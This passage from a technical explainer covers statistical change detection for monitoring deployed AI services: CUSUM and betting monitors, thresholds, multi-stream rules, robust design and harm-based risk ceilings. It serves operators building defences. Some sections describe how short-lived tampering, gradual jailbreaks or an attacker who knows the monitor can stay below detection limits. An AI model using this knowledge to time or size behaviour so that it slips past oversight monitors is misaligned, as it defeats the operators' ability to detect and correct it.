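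The rules need thresholds set by simulation. Chan proves that a log-scale threshold of 18.4 guarantees an ARL of at least 5,000, but simulation gives a threshold of 4.25. An operator who can't trust the baseline enough to simulate from it would need the higher threshold and would lose much of the rules' advantage.

Mei's sum should do best when the change reaches streams at different times, but it had little or no advantage in Chan's simulation of such changes. When the change was one standard deviation, Mei's sum took 11.9 observations to detect it and Chan's rule took 10.4 or 10.9, depending on its setting. At half a standard deviation, Mei's sum took 20.7 and Chan's rule took 20.7 or 23.0.

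Gong and colleagues repeated the 100-stream experiment and report shorter delays for higher criticism when few streams change, with 16.3 observations for one stream and 8.2 for five. When all 100 streams changed, it took 2.3 observations, about twice as long as Chan's rule. Dense methods can be very slow to detect sparse changes. A rule that sums the logs of the p-values took 613 observations to detect a change in one stream.

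The lead over Chan's rule is probably smaller than these numbers indicate. Gong and colleagues also tested a rule that uses only the smallest p-value, which is nearly the same as using the largest single stream. It took 18.2 observations to detect a change in one stream, while the largest-stream rule in the table took 25.5. Even 100 CUSUMs tuned to exactly the right shift should need about 23 at this ARL, so the thresholds may be looser than the stated ARL requires. The reported threshold for the higher-criticism statistic is also 9.93, although the statistic as printed can't exceed 5 with 100 streams and their settings. Anyone implementing the method should calibrate it from scratch.

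### Known groups of categories

An operator often knows which categories are likely to change together. A fault in a search tool affects every category that uses search, and a tokenizer bug might affect a few languages. The class of possible subsets is then a short list instead of all 10¹⁵.

*Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) studies changes that affect an unknown subset of sensors, when the distributions before the change and after it for each subset are known. It compares each rule's detection delay with that of a CUSUM designed for the affected subset. The difference between the two delays stays bounded for every subset in the class if the rule is second-order optimal, but can grow without limit as the ARL grows if the rule is optimal only to first order.

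Giving a subset weight ω in a mixture adds at most log(1/ω) to the evidence needed to detect a change in that subset, whatever the ARL. If the class has 81 members, say 50 categories, 20 tools, 10 languages and the whole traffic, equal weights add at most 4.4 units for each. For the five categories in the earlier example, a mixture over all 2.1 million sets of five adds 14.6 units, which brings the delay to about 800 responses, compared with 310 for a known set and 1,400 for pooling.

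Fellouris and Sokolov prove second-order optimality for a GLR over subsets and for Xie and Siegmund's rule with any value of p. Mei's sum is only first-order optimal. They also warn that the multi-chart CUSUM loses even first-order optimality under some reasonable-looking choices of separate thresholds for each stream. Operators may well want separate thresholds when categories have very different traffic or baselines.

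If a classifier is too expensive to run on all traffic, the operator can monitor one category at a time. The scanning rules that Halme and Koivunen review follow one stream (here, one category) until its CUSUM raises an alarm or returns to zero, and then move to the next. When a change affects only one stream, the worst-case delay of one such rule exceeds that of a monitor that sees every stream by a bounded amount. The bound depends on the number of streams, so the extra delay could still be long with 50 categories.

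### Estimating many shifts at once

The list of subsets specifies which categories change but not by how much. If every stream can shift by a different unknown amount, the worst-case evidence required rises from log(ARL) to about log(ARL) + (K/2) × log log(ARL), where K is the number of streams. For 50 streams and an ARL of 10,000, the first term is 9.2 and the second is 55.5. The formula omits a constant, so the total is only a rough guide, but the unknown sizes clearly add more to the required evidence than the limit on false alarms does.

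A plug-in CUSUM, which estimates the shifts from recent data, has the same difficulty. For normal data with unit variance, its average gain per time step is KL minus half the mean squared error of the estimate. Halme, Veeravalli and Koivunen (2024) reduce that error in *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* by pulling each stream's estimate towards the average of all the streams. The pull is stronger when noise could explain most of the differences between the estimates.

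With 20 streams, a window of 50 observations and a total KL of 0.5, the ordinary estimate has a squared error of 20/50, which leaves a gain of 0.30 per step. If all the streams shift equally, the James–Stein estimate has an error of about 3/50, which raises the gain to 0.47. James–Stein estimation never has a larger total error than the ordinary estimate in this model, whatever the true shifts are, so there's no reason to prefer the ordinary one.

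Halme and colleagues compared both versions with a GLR on 20 streams at an ARL of 2,000. They varied the number of affected streams but kept the total KL at 0.5, so a change in more streams meant a smaller shift in each. The GLR detected very sparse changes faster, but the James–Stein versions were faster once the change affected about eight of the 20 streams. The James–Stein versions beat the ordinary plug-in versions throughout.

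Halme and Koivunen found a similar pattern with 100 streams, an ARL of about 1,000 and changes in 1, 25, 50 or 100 streams. Xie and Siegmund's and Chan's rules were among the fastest for sparse changes, and the James–Stein CUSUM became more competitive as the change spread. The GLR's delay barely depended on the number of affected streams. An operator who expects a model update to shift every category slightly should therefore consider James–Stein, and one who fears a fault in a single tool shouldn't. (Running a sparse and a dense monitor together is also possible.)

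### Changes that last only a short time

An attacker might route traffic to an altered model for a few minutes and then switch back. CUSUM's optimality doesn't cover this case, because Lorden's criterion assumes that the change persists. After a short change ends, the statistic drifts back down, and CUSUM may never raise an alarm.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* distinguishes three situations. Pollution may still be worth detecting after it has stopped flowing, so average delay remains a sensible measure. An alarm raised after an attack has done its damage counts as a miss. A radar track may last a long time, but the operator needs to detect it within a short interval. In the last two situations, the designer should maximize the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after the change starts.

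For the attack, the useful measure of false alarms is also local, because a long ARL doesn't by itself keep the risk low in every interval (*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection*, 2017). *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* therefore caps the probability of a false alarm in the next m observations, given that none has occurred yet, at some level α. This guarantees an ARL of at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. For example, a cap of 1% on any day with 50,000 responses implies an ARL of about 5 million responses. For a CUSUM, though, the two measures nearly match, because its time to a false alarm is roughly exponential when the ARL is long.

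The detection rule that maximum likelihood gives depends on what the designer knows about how long the change lasts. If the designer knows nothing about it, the rule is the ordinary CUSUM. If the change is known to last at most M observations, the rule is a CUSUM that considers only change points within the last M observations. If the change is known to last exactly M observations, the rule is a finite moving average, which compares the sum of the last M log scores with a threshold.

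For flags, a finite moving average is a count of the flagged responses among the last M. The designer doesn't have to assume a new rate, since the same count is used whatever the size of the rise. However, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the method seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the actual duration of the change. The choice between the finite moving average and the windowed CUSUM matters less. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) reports that they perform equally well as the false-alarm probability tends to zero, if the windowed CUSUM uses the best variable threshold.

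*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) derives a rule for the case where an alarm counts only if it comes within the first ξ observations after a change. Its statistic is a truncated SR sum that includes only the last ξ candidate change points, because an alarm for an earlier one would be too late. For ξ = 1, the rule uses only the newest observation, as Shewhart's charts did. For ξ = 2, the statistic is Lₙ × (1 + Lₙ₋₁). The best alarm boundary depends on the recent likelihood ratios, since strong evidence now is also useful at the next step.

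Tajer and Heydari simulated a one-standard-deviation shift with a two-observation window. At an ARL near 100, their truncated rule succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a Shewhart chart, 9.9% for CUSUM and 2.3% for SR. These are each method's worst results over five possible change points. At an ARL near 20, the truncated rule, the Shewhart chart and CUSUM all had success rates between 43% and 46%. Tajer and Heydari prove that their rule is exactly optimal for an average over change points, but they don't claim that it is optimal in the worst case for windows of two or more observations.

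CUSUM and SR do poorly in such short windows because their statistics can't rise fast enough. In another of the paper's examples, a single likelihood ratio never exceeds 5, so SR can reach at most 30 within two observations of a fresh start. A flagged response in the running example also has a likelihood ratio of 5. CUSUM therefore needs at least six flags to reach a threshold of 9.21 from zero, and can't detect an attack on five responses even if the classifier flags all of them.

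The special boundary matters much less for longer windows. Tajer and Heydari prove that, as the ARL grows, a constant threshold detects the change with probability approaching one if the window exceeds log(ARL)/KL by some fixed percentage. In their simulations, when the window was shorter than this, detection became less likely as the ARL grew. So the basic delay law gives a rough minimum duration for a detectable attack. At an ARL of 10,000, that is about 109 responses for a rise to 10% and 31 for a rise to 20%.

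An attack that lasts 50 responses with a 10% flag rate is therefore hard to detect. A CUSUM tuned to 10% and starting from zero detects it only about 14% of the time with the universal threshold of 9.21, and about 46% of the time with the calibrated threshold of 5.73, which still gives an ARL of about 10,000. A moving count that raises an alarm at six flags among the last 50 responses detects it roughly 40% of the time, with an ARL of more than 20,000. For flags, calibrating the threshold helps far more than switching to a rule designed for short changes.

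An attack confined to one category is even harder to detect. At 50,000 responses a day, each of the 50 categories gets about 42 responses an hour. Detecting a rise to 20% in one category takes about 31 of its responses, so an hour of tampering is close to the shortest that can be detected, and half an hour would usually go undetected.

If a late alarm is still useful, the operator can also search the logs afterwards. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that the largest CUSUM value over n observations can test for a change that has already ended. A threshold of log((n + 1)/α) keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α. For a day of 50,000 responses and a 1% false-alarm probability, the threshold is 15.4. At a flag rate of 10%, an attack has to last about 180 responses to supply that much evidence on average.

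## Using knowledge of what form the change takes

Knowing what form a change will take saves the most time when many forms are possible. A flag rate can only rise or fall. A monitor that splits its stake equally between the two directions needs log 2, or 0.69, more units of evidence than one that bets only on rises. For a jump to 10%, that is about 8 more responses. If 50 streams can each shift by a different amount, the extra evidence needed is about 55 units by the formula given earlier. A designer who knows the pattern of the shifts, say from a past incident, needs almost none of that extra evidence.

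If the pattern turns out to be wrong, the monitor may be slower than one that assumed nothing, or may miss the change altogether.

### Designing for the hardest case

A least favourable distribution is a member of the alternative class so hard to tell from the baseline that a monitor designed for it protects against the whole class. When the baseline is also a class, the designer needs a least favourable pair, one distribution from each class. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) gives a condition for such a pair, using the pair's log-likelihood ratio as the score. For every level t, the pair's baseline member must have the highest probability in the baseline class of scoring at least t, and its alternative member must have the lowest such probability in the alternative class.

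Under this condition and mild technical ones, a CUSUM designed for the pair minimizes the worst-case delay in Lorden's sense. For Pollak's criterion, the paper's result holds only when ARLs are long and the baseline is known.

If the baseline is "at most 2%" and the alternative is "at least 3%", the pair is 2% and 3%, which matches the rule of tuning to the smallest important change. This pair protects the whole class because adding flags to a stream can never delay the alarm. For example, flagging a random 7.2% of the unflagged responses in a stream with a 3% flag rate raises the rate to 10%. Each added flag raises a score, and raising a score can never lower the CUSUM, so the alarm comes at the same time or earlier. Similarly, removing flags from a 2% stream can only postpone a false alarm.

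The argument still holds if the rate varies after the change, as long as it never drops below 3%. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version in which the least favourable distribution can vary over time. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extends it to varying baselines and several streams.

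A designer could apply this result to detecting a jailbreak that spreads gradually, by tuning the monitor to the slowest climb that matters. Suppose the flag rate climbs steadily from 2% to 10% over five days, at 50,000 responses a day. With a threshold of 1.5 million, a monitor tuned to this ramp detects it after about 26,000 responses, to first order. A CUSUM tuned to a constant 3% takes about 29,000. The ramp-tuned monitor is only about an hour and a half faster, and it can't use CUSUM's one-line recursion because each candidate change point implies a different current rate. The plain CUSUM seems the better choice here.

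Unnikrishnan and colleagues measured how much designing for the worst case slows the detection of larger changes. They used normally distributed data, an ARL of 1,000 and possible shifts of 0.1 to 3 standard deviations. The table gives worst-case delays.

| Actual shift | CUSUM that knows the shift | CUSUM tuned to 0.1 | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 117 | 184 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
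| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 22 | 12 |

The worst-case CUSUM takes half as long as the GLR at the smallest shift and nearly twice as long at a shift of 1.

The same approach can protect a monitor of raw risk scores against corrupted data. In a contamination class, a share ε of the observations can follow any distribution. The least favourable pair then gives the ordinary likelihood ratio, clipped at both ends. For a shift in the mean from 0 to 1 with ε at 5%, no observation can multiply or divide the evidence by more than about 2.6. In the paper's simulations, this protection raised the delay from 9.1 observations to 15.1. With ε at 0.5%, the delay rose only from 10.4 to 11.3.

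*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) covers an operator who has several tests but can run only one at a time. Its algorithm uses the least favourable distribution for each test and limits how often each test runs before a change. The algorithm is first-order optimal and is relevant when some classifiers are too expensive to run on every response.

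### Tampering by someone who knows the monitor

The argument for worst-case design is strongest when an attacker knows the monitor, because the attacker can choose the change that the monitor detects most slowly. In the earlier comparison at 50,000 responses a day, an attacker who holds the rate at 3% gets about 340 more flagged responses past a CUSUM tuned to 10% than past one tuned to 3%. The CUSUM tuned to 3% lets through only 32 more flagged responses than normal during that attack, and about 20 more than normal during attacks at 5% to 20%.

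The attacker can still stay below 3%, where this design provides no guarantee. The designer should therefore set the boundary at the lowest rate at which an attack would do real damage, even if a larger attack seems more likely.

### When there is no least favourable distribution

Some alternatives have no least favourable member. If the alternative is "below 1% or above 3%", a CUSUM tuned to 3% protects against every rise, but its scores drop when the rate falls. A monitor tuned to falls has the opposite problem, so the designer needs a monitor for each direction or a mixture that covers both.

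The method also fails if the alternative is everything outside the baseline. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, note that no natural gap separates such an alternative from the baseline. A bet designed for the hardest case then gains nothing, as with the GROW criterion.

The method learns the alternative from the data. The baseline is the set of distributions close to a known distribution over d outcomes, with a tolerance for how far the probability of any event may move. After each observation, the method estimates the current distribution, finds the nearest member of the baseline set, and uses the likelihood ratio of the two, which is again clipped, as its next bet. The expected loss after n observations, compared with knowing the new distribution, is at most the logarithm of the binomial coefficient (n + d − 1 choose d − 1).

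Flags have two outcomes (d = 2), so the loss from having to learn the rate is at most log(n + 1) after n responses. Suppose the baseline is 2% with a tolerance of one percentage point, so it runs from 1% to 3%. If the flag rate rises to 10%, reaching a threshold of 10,000 takes about 174 responses when the new rate is known, and at most about 280 when the method has to learn it. The loss grows quickly with the number of outcomes, and with ten outcomes the bound after 1,000 observations is 49 units. The paper's guarantees also apply to a test in which the data follow one distribution throughout, so a change monitor would have to keep opening new bets.

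### Learning the alternative from examples

For raw text, nobody can write down the possible post-change distributions, but the operator may have examples of them. Ram and Ramdas describe drawing a neighbourhood around such examples and tuning a CUSUM to the distribution in it that is closest to the baseline. The operator can also train a classifier to separate clean responses from those collected in past incidents or red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack the model.

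If the classifier estimates a probability c that a response comes from the changed system, the estimated likelihood ratio is

L = c/(1 − c) × (number of clean examples)/(number of changed examples).

With 9,000 clean and 1,000 changed examples, a classifier that had learned nothing would give every response a 0.1 probability of being changed. A response with c = 0.5 therefore has a likelihood ratio L of 9. The CUSUM uses the logarithm of L. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (2022) uses this conversion for high-dimensional data, with a training loss that approximates the true log-likelihood ratio. Detectors that process a model's output token by token can also use learned scores, as Itkin does for hallucinations.

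If each observation depends on the previous one, a likelihood ratio for single observations isn't enough. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) estimates one ratio for single observations and another for consecutive pairs. Dividing the pair's ratio by the ratio for its first observation gives the evidence that the second observation adds.

Training one classifier on examples from several kinds of incident has the same problem as averaging likelihood ratios response by response. The classifier learns the ratio for the average incident, which may not resemble any real incident. It is safer to train a separate classifier for each kind of incident and average their running statistics.

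Another approach assumes label shift, meaning that only the mix of classes changes, while responses within each class look the same as before. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful responses and 1.2% of harmless ones. If 1% of responses are harmful, the flag rate is about 2%, and if 11% are, it is about 10%. The designer can therefore calculate the flag rate to assume after the change without any examples of the change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) builds a CUSUM from classifier predictions under this assumption. The assumption fails if an attacker finds harmful responses that the classifier doesn't recognize, because the classifier then flags less than 80% of harmful responses.

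### False alarms from a learned ratio

A learned ratio can average slightly more than one on clean data, in which case the threshold of 1/α no longer gives any guarantee about false alarms. If the average is 1.01 and responses are independent, a single bet's expected value after 1,000 clean responses is about 21,000 times its starting stake.

*DeepLLR-CUSUM* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues) corrects for this in two steps. It first rescales the log scores so that the ratio averages one on clean data, then chooses the threshold by resampling blocks of consecutive clean scores, which preserves short-range dependence. The classifier is a small neural network trained on data from before and after the change.

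*DeepLLR-CUSUM* was tested on hourly network telemetry from CESNET, a Czech research network, with artificial changes added to the data's shape and dependence. It had delays of 1.2 to 1.3 samples, compared with 28 to 55 for a CUSUM on the forecast errors of an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. However, a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data took only 1.3 to 1.5 samples. The experiment therefore shows that the LSTM version was slow, but gives little evidence that learning the likelihood ratio helps much. It also used service telemetry, so it did not test whether the method detects changes in an AI model's behaviour.

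### Betting on predicted labels

In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use a classifier instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. The classifier labels each observation as either "baseline" or one of several known changes. They require it to be "separable", meaning that for data from the baseline and from each change, it predicts the correct label more often than any other, though possibly less than half the time.

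Before each observation, the method finds the most common label so far. If that is "baseline", it doesn't bet. Otherwise, it bets that the next prediction will be that label rather than "baseline". A stake of half the capital increases the capital by 50% if the prediction matches, reduces it by 50% if the prediction is "baseline", and leaves it unchanged for any other label. On clean data, "baseline" is at least as common as any other label, so the bet has no expected profit. The method averages over all stakes from zero to the whole capital.

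To detect changes, Hsu and Shekhar start a new bet at every observation and use the largest, as CUSUM does. A threshold of 1/α then gives the usual ARL guarantee. The worst-case delay is at most on the order of log(1/(αΔ))/Δ², where Δ is how much more often the classifier predicts the correct label than "baseline" after the change. Each bet should count only the labels since it started, because a long clean history would keep "baseline" the most common label well after a change.

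The method doesn't require knowledge of how often each label occurs, but this makes it slower. In the paper's change-detection experiment, the classifier was right about 93% of the time both before and after the change. With an ARL of 10,000, the basic delay law gives a delay of about 4 observations for a CUSUM given these rates. The label bet can at most double its capital at each observation, so it needs at least 14, and its best growth rate implies about 20. After Hsu and Shekhar fitted a scaling constant to the results, the simulated delays followed the predicted trend as α varied.

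The most common label can also help the operator find the cause. In an experiment with photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds, the method correctly identified the new source in all 300 runs at each of ten values of α.

The flag example does not satisfy separability. When the flag rate rises from 2% to 10%, 90% of responses are still unflagged, so "baseline" remains the most common label. The method therefore suits changes that affect most responses, such as a replaced model. For rare failures, the operator would have to classify batches of responses instead.

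### Ignoring changes in volume

Sometimes the designer knows which changes the monitor should ignore. Statisticians use the term "nuisance" for a quantity that varies for ordinary reasons and isn't of interest. When mortgage rates fall, for example, many borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A model that predicts these prepayments will then underestimate their number, even if it still ranks the loans correctly.

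*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) removes this nuisance by treating each month's number of prepayments as given and monitoring only which loans prepay. It assumes that a loan's true log-odds of prepayment are a + b × (the model's log-odds), where the level a can change every month. The slope b measures how strongly the model's log-odds relate to prepayment, and equals 1 if differences between loans in the model's log-odds match the differences in their true log-odds.

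Suppose a portfolio has two loans with predicted prepayment odds of 4 and 1, and exactly one prepays. The probability that it is the first loan is 4ᵇ/(4ᵇ + 1), where b is the slope. This is 0.8 for a slope of 1 and 0.67 for a slope of 0.5. The level cancels because it multiplies both odds by the same factor. The likelihood ratio for a slope of 0.5 against a slope of 1 is 0.67/0.8, or 0.83, if the first loan prepays, and 0.33/0.2, or 1.67, if the second does. When the slope is 1, the ratio's expected value is 1, so it is an e-value whatever the level is.

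The same calculation works for thousands of loans. The test multiplies the monthly ratios, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the slope stays at or above a chosen boundary. Xu also uses an SR version, which restarts every month, and a separate monitor for the level.

Xu tested the monitors on loan records from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, with 20,000 loans a month and a slope boundary of 0.646. The final test period ran from January 2016 to August 2025 and covered one model retrained every January and another left unchanged. The level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018 for both models, while the slope test raised none. Under Xu's procedure, a lender would therefore recalibrate the predicted level without reviewing how the model ranks loans. A different rule, which looks for any change in slope, detected a fall in the unchanged model's slope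 in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019.

These results are less conclusive than they may appear. Xu wrongly predicted that the slope monitor would raise an alarm for the unchanged model in the final period, and chose the product of monthly ratios as the main slope test after seeing the results.

In simulations, ignoring the level slowed detection. Xu gradually lowered the slope from 1 to 0.55, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm probability over 144 months at the boundary. The SR version detected 99% of these changes, with a median delay of 45 months. A score CUSUM, which doesn't ignore the level, detected all of them, with a median delay of 16 months. But when only the level changed, the score CUSUM raised an alarm in 81% of runs and the SR version in none. Part of the SR version's delay comes from its tolerance, since a slope of 0.55 is only slightly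 below the boundary. The SR version also raised no alarm when Xu shuffled 20% of the scores among the loans.

An AI operator could use the same method with a model that predicts each prompt's chance of a flagged response. Given the day's number of flags, the monitor would react if they started coming from prompts that the model considered safe. It would miss a jailbreak that multiplied every prompt's odds by the same factor, so the operator would still need to monitor the overall rate. (Ignoring volume is also different from ignoring harmless changes, which requires a measure of harm.)

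### Testing the assumption before deployment

For a one-sided alternative, the operator can replay past incidents through the monitor's scoring rule. At every score level, the share of each harmful incident's scores above that level should be at least as large as under the assumed boundary distribution. For flags, no harmful incident should have had a flag rate below 3%. The operator should also check clean days. With 50,000 responses, a clean day at 2.2% is about three standard errors above 2%, so even a few such days are strong evidence against a baseline of "at most 2%". For a ramp, the operator should look for past incidents that grew more slowly than the assumed minimum.

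A classifier needs testing on a kind of incident that was not in its training data. The operator can leave out one kind, train on the rest and average the log-likelihood ratios on the one left out. If the average is negative, the CUSUM would drift down during such an incident. The likelihood ratio should average at most one on fresh clean data. A few very large values can dominate that average, so it makes sense to cap the ratio in both the test and the monitor.

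To check the label shift assumption, the operator can count by hand how many of the harmful responses in a past incident the classifier flagged. If the classifier flags 80% of harmful responses in normal testing but flagged only half of 200 from the incident, the assumption is clearly wrong.

Hsu and Shekhar's method requires a table of how often the classifier predicts each label for each source. One of their classifiers labelled clean examples correctly 48% of the time, and the most common wrong label accounted for 27%. With 1,000 fresh clean examples, the 21-point gap would be about eight standard errors, which is strong evidence that the correct label is the most common one. Their robustness result implies that the classifier remains separable if less than about 10 percentage points of probability move between labels in deployment. The operator should repeat the check for different days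 and categories, because the false-alarm guarantee depends on "baseline" staying the most common label on clean traffic.

An operator can test a monitor designed to be unaffected by a nuisance variable by checking whether the monitored quantity changes with that variable on clean data. In Xu's development data, the retrained model's slope had a correlation of −0.36 with mortgage rates, compared with +0.02 in data simulated with a constant slope. Mortgage rates therefore seem to have affected which loans prepaid as well as how many, so conditioning on the number of prepayments probably didn't remove all of the rates' effect.

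The assumed straight-line relationship between predicted and true log-odds also needs testing. For the retrained model, Xu's test for curvature rejected a straight line in 16 of 144 development months and 19 of 116 later months, compared with about 7 and 6 expected by chance. In simulations with stronger curvature than in the loan data, a change in the mix of loans raised the false-alarm probability from 4.2% to 7.8%.

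The operator should repeat these tests whenever the scoring model changes. When Xu doubled every log-odds value, the ranking of the loans stayed the same, but the rule that looks for any change in slope raised an alarm that month.

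## Alarming only when the change does harm

A monitor that passes all of these tests can still raise unnecessary alarms, because traffic can change without the model doing any worse. Suppose human reviewers would judge 2% of a service's responses harmful. The table lists four changes to that service.

| Change | What changes | Harmful responses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese prompts grow from 5% to 10% of traffic, with 2% of responses harmful in every language | inputs | 2% |
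| Medical prompts, which get harmful responses 6% of the time, grow from 10% to 20% of traffic | inputs | 2.4% |
| A silent update makes the model answer the same prompts less safely | input–output relation | 10% |
| A silent update makes the model answer the same prompts more safely | input–output relation | 1% |

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, and concept drift is a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. Neither necessarily raises the risk, which is the average loss over responses. The loss scores each response from 0 to 1. Here it is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so the risk is the share of responses that are harmful.

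*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tests for covariate shift, concept drift and a loss of performance beyond a set tolerance. It cites a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

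### Alarms about harmless changes

A CUSUM on prompt language, tuned to a rise in the Portuguese share from 5% to 10%, detects the growth after about 560 responses at an ARL of 100,000, which takes 16 minutes at 50,000 responses a day. The alarm is correct because the inputs did change, but someone has to spend time investigating it to find that the model is as safe as before.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argued that monitors should ignore changes that do no harm, and much of the later work on harmful shifts builds on their method. In one simulation, they gave a classifier data from two overlapping classes and slowly changed how common each class was. Their set-up implies that the classifier's error rate is normally about 12.7%, and that it averages 13% during a drift they call benign and 24% during one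 they call harmful. Conformal test martingales behaved much the same in both cases, even with a score designed to reflect the classifier's mistakes. The only drift they detected consistently was a much sharper one.

How drastic a change looks is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. Shifting arguably looks the mildest to a person, but it was the only corruption that consistently raised the error rate beyond their 10% tolerance. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest consistently did enough damage to matter.

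More data makes the problem worse, because with enough observations a test can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99% (Heinrichs, 2023, *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*). Heinrichs also cites a study in which 91% of models degraded over time, so a monitor that tests for any change at all will almost certainly raise an alarm eventually.

### A tolerance margin

The remedy is to define the baseline by risk and add a margin. If r is the normal risk and m is the margin, the baseline class contains every distribution with a risk of at most r + m, and the alternative contains every distribution with a higher risk. With r = 2% and m = 1 percentage point, three of the four changes in the table fall inside the baseline. The fourth, the update that raises the harmful share to 10%, falls outside it.

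The margin can also be relative, such as "at most 20% above normal", or the operator can set a fixed ceiling without reference to the normal risk. Heinrichs puts a margin on both sides, because an unexplained improvement may deserve a look too. (An audit of a model behind an API needs a similar margin for ordinary variation in behaviour.)

A margin slows detection, as any wider baseline does, so the operator should set it just below the smallest rise that would prompt action.

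Podkopaev and Ramdas address the case where the operator has to estimate the normal risk. Their method uses labelled reference data to compute an upper confidence bound on the normal risk. It then updates a lower bound on the risk in deployment after every labelled observation. This lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, so the operator can check it at any time. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the margin. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The losses must be bounded and independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

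The two bounds effectively widen the margin. If reviewers find 20 harmful responses in 1,000 reference responses, the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. With a margin of one percentage point, the monitor then needs evidence of a risk above 3.9%, although the operator asked for 3%.

For drifting data, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which dilutes a late change. If the risk is 2% for the first 10,000 reviewed responses and then jumps to 10%, the true average takes another 1,429 reviewed responses to reach 3%. Starting a new test at every observation, as SR does with its bets, would avoid this, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that it also gives an ARL guarantee. For a detector built from confidence sequences, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the risk rises.

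### Betting against a risk ceiling

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of its average since deployment. Their baseline is that, at every step, the expected loss given everything so far is at most a ceiling c. In the example, c is 3%, which already includes the margin. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each labelled response:

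Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ × (zₙ − c)).

Here zₙ is the loss and λₙ is the stake, which the monitor sets before the loss is known. The stake must lie between 0 and 1/c so that the wealth can't become negative. The wealth is an e-process, so if the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. This holds for any kind of drift, even if the losses are dependent.

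Ideally, the stake would maximize the average growth of the log wealth after the change. Timans and colleagues use a quick approximation based on the mean μ̂ and variance σ̂² of past losses:

λ = (μ̂ − c) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − c)²).

The stake is zero if this value is negative and is never more than 1/(2c). If past losses average 10%, their variance is 0.09 and the stake is 0.07/(0.09 + 0.0049), or 0.74. A harmful response then raises the wealth by 72%, and a harmless one lowers it by 2.2%. At a true rate of 10%, the log wealth grows by 0.034 per response on average.

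The ideal stake in this example is 2.4, which turns the bet into the likelihood ratio of 10% to 3% and gives a growth of 0.053. The approximation therefore takes about 57% longer than the ideal stake to reach any threshold. Timans and colleagues found that the approximation performed about as well as direct maximization, but their experiments used a ceiling of 10%. An operator monitoring rarer harms should compute the ideal stake numerically or average over several stakes.

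Their delay bound has a simple derivation for a small, fixed stake λ. Suppose the change comes after T responses and the new risk exceeds the ceiling by μ. The log wealth then grows by about λμ per response. Before the change, in the worst case of no losses at all, it falls by about λc per response. The monitor has to regain what it lost and then gain log(1/δ), so the expected delay is about

(log(1/δ) + Tλc) / (λμ).

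With T = 10,000, δ = 10% and a stake of 0.74, this gives about 4,330 responses, all but 45 of which are needed to recover lost wealth. If 2% of the earlier responses were harmful, the recovery takes 1,429 responses, as many as the running average needs to reach 3%.

Setting the stake to zero when past losses are low stops the wealth from shrinking. But if the mean covers the whole history, the monitor won't start betting until those 1,429 responses have passed. Timans and colleagues therefore use a sliding window, which makes the stakes noisier. When 2% of responses are harmful, a window of 50 contains two or more harmful ones about a quarter of the time, and the monitor places a bet that loses on average. Opening a new bet at every response, as SR does, seems better.

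In one of their experiments, a classifier learned to recognize land use from satellite images taken in 2002–2012 and then labeled images from 2013–2017. It returned a set of possible labels for each image, and the monitored risk was the chance that the set left out the correct one. An uncorrected running average sometimes raised the alarm too early. Among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting monitor had the shortest delays. Experiments on outlier detection and the wear of a ship's gas turbine gave similar results.

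Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for every candidate decision threshold and discard a threshold when its bet reaches 1/δ. An operator could do the same for the score above which a safety classifier blocks a response. But the guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever surviving threshold looks best.

### When nobody labels the responses

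All these methods need someone to label each response as harmful or harmless soon after it appears. Human reviewers can't read 50,000 responses a day, and some outcomes take months to emerge.

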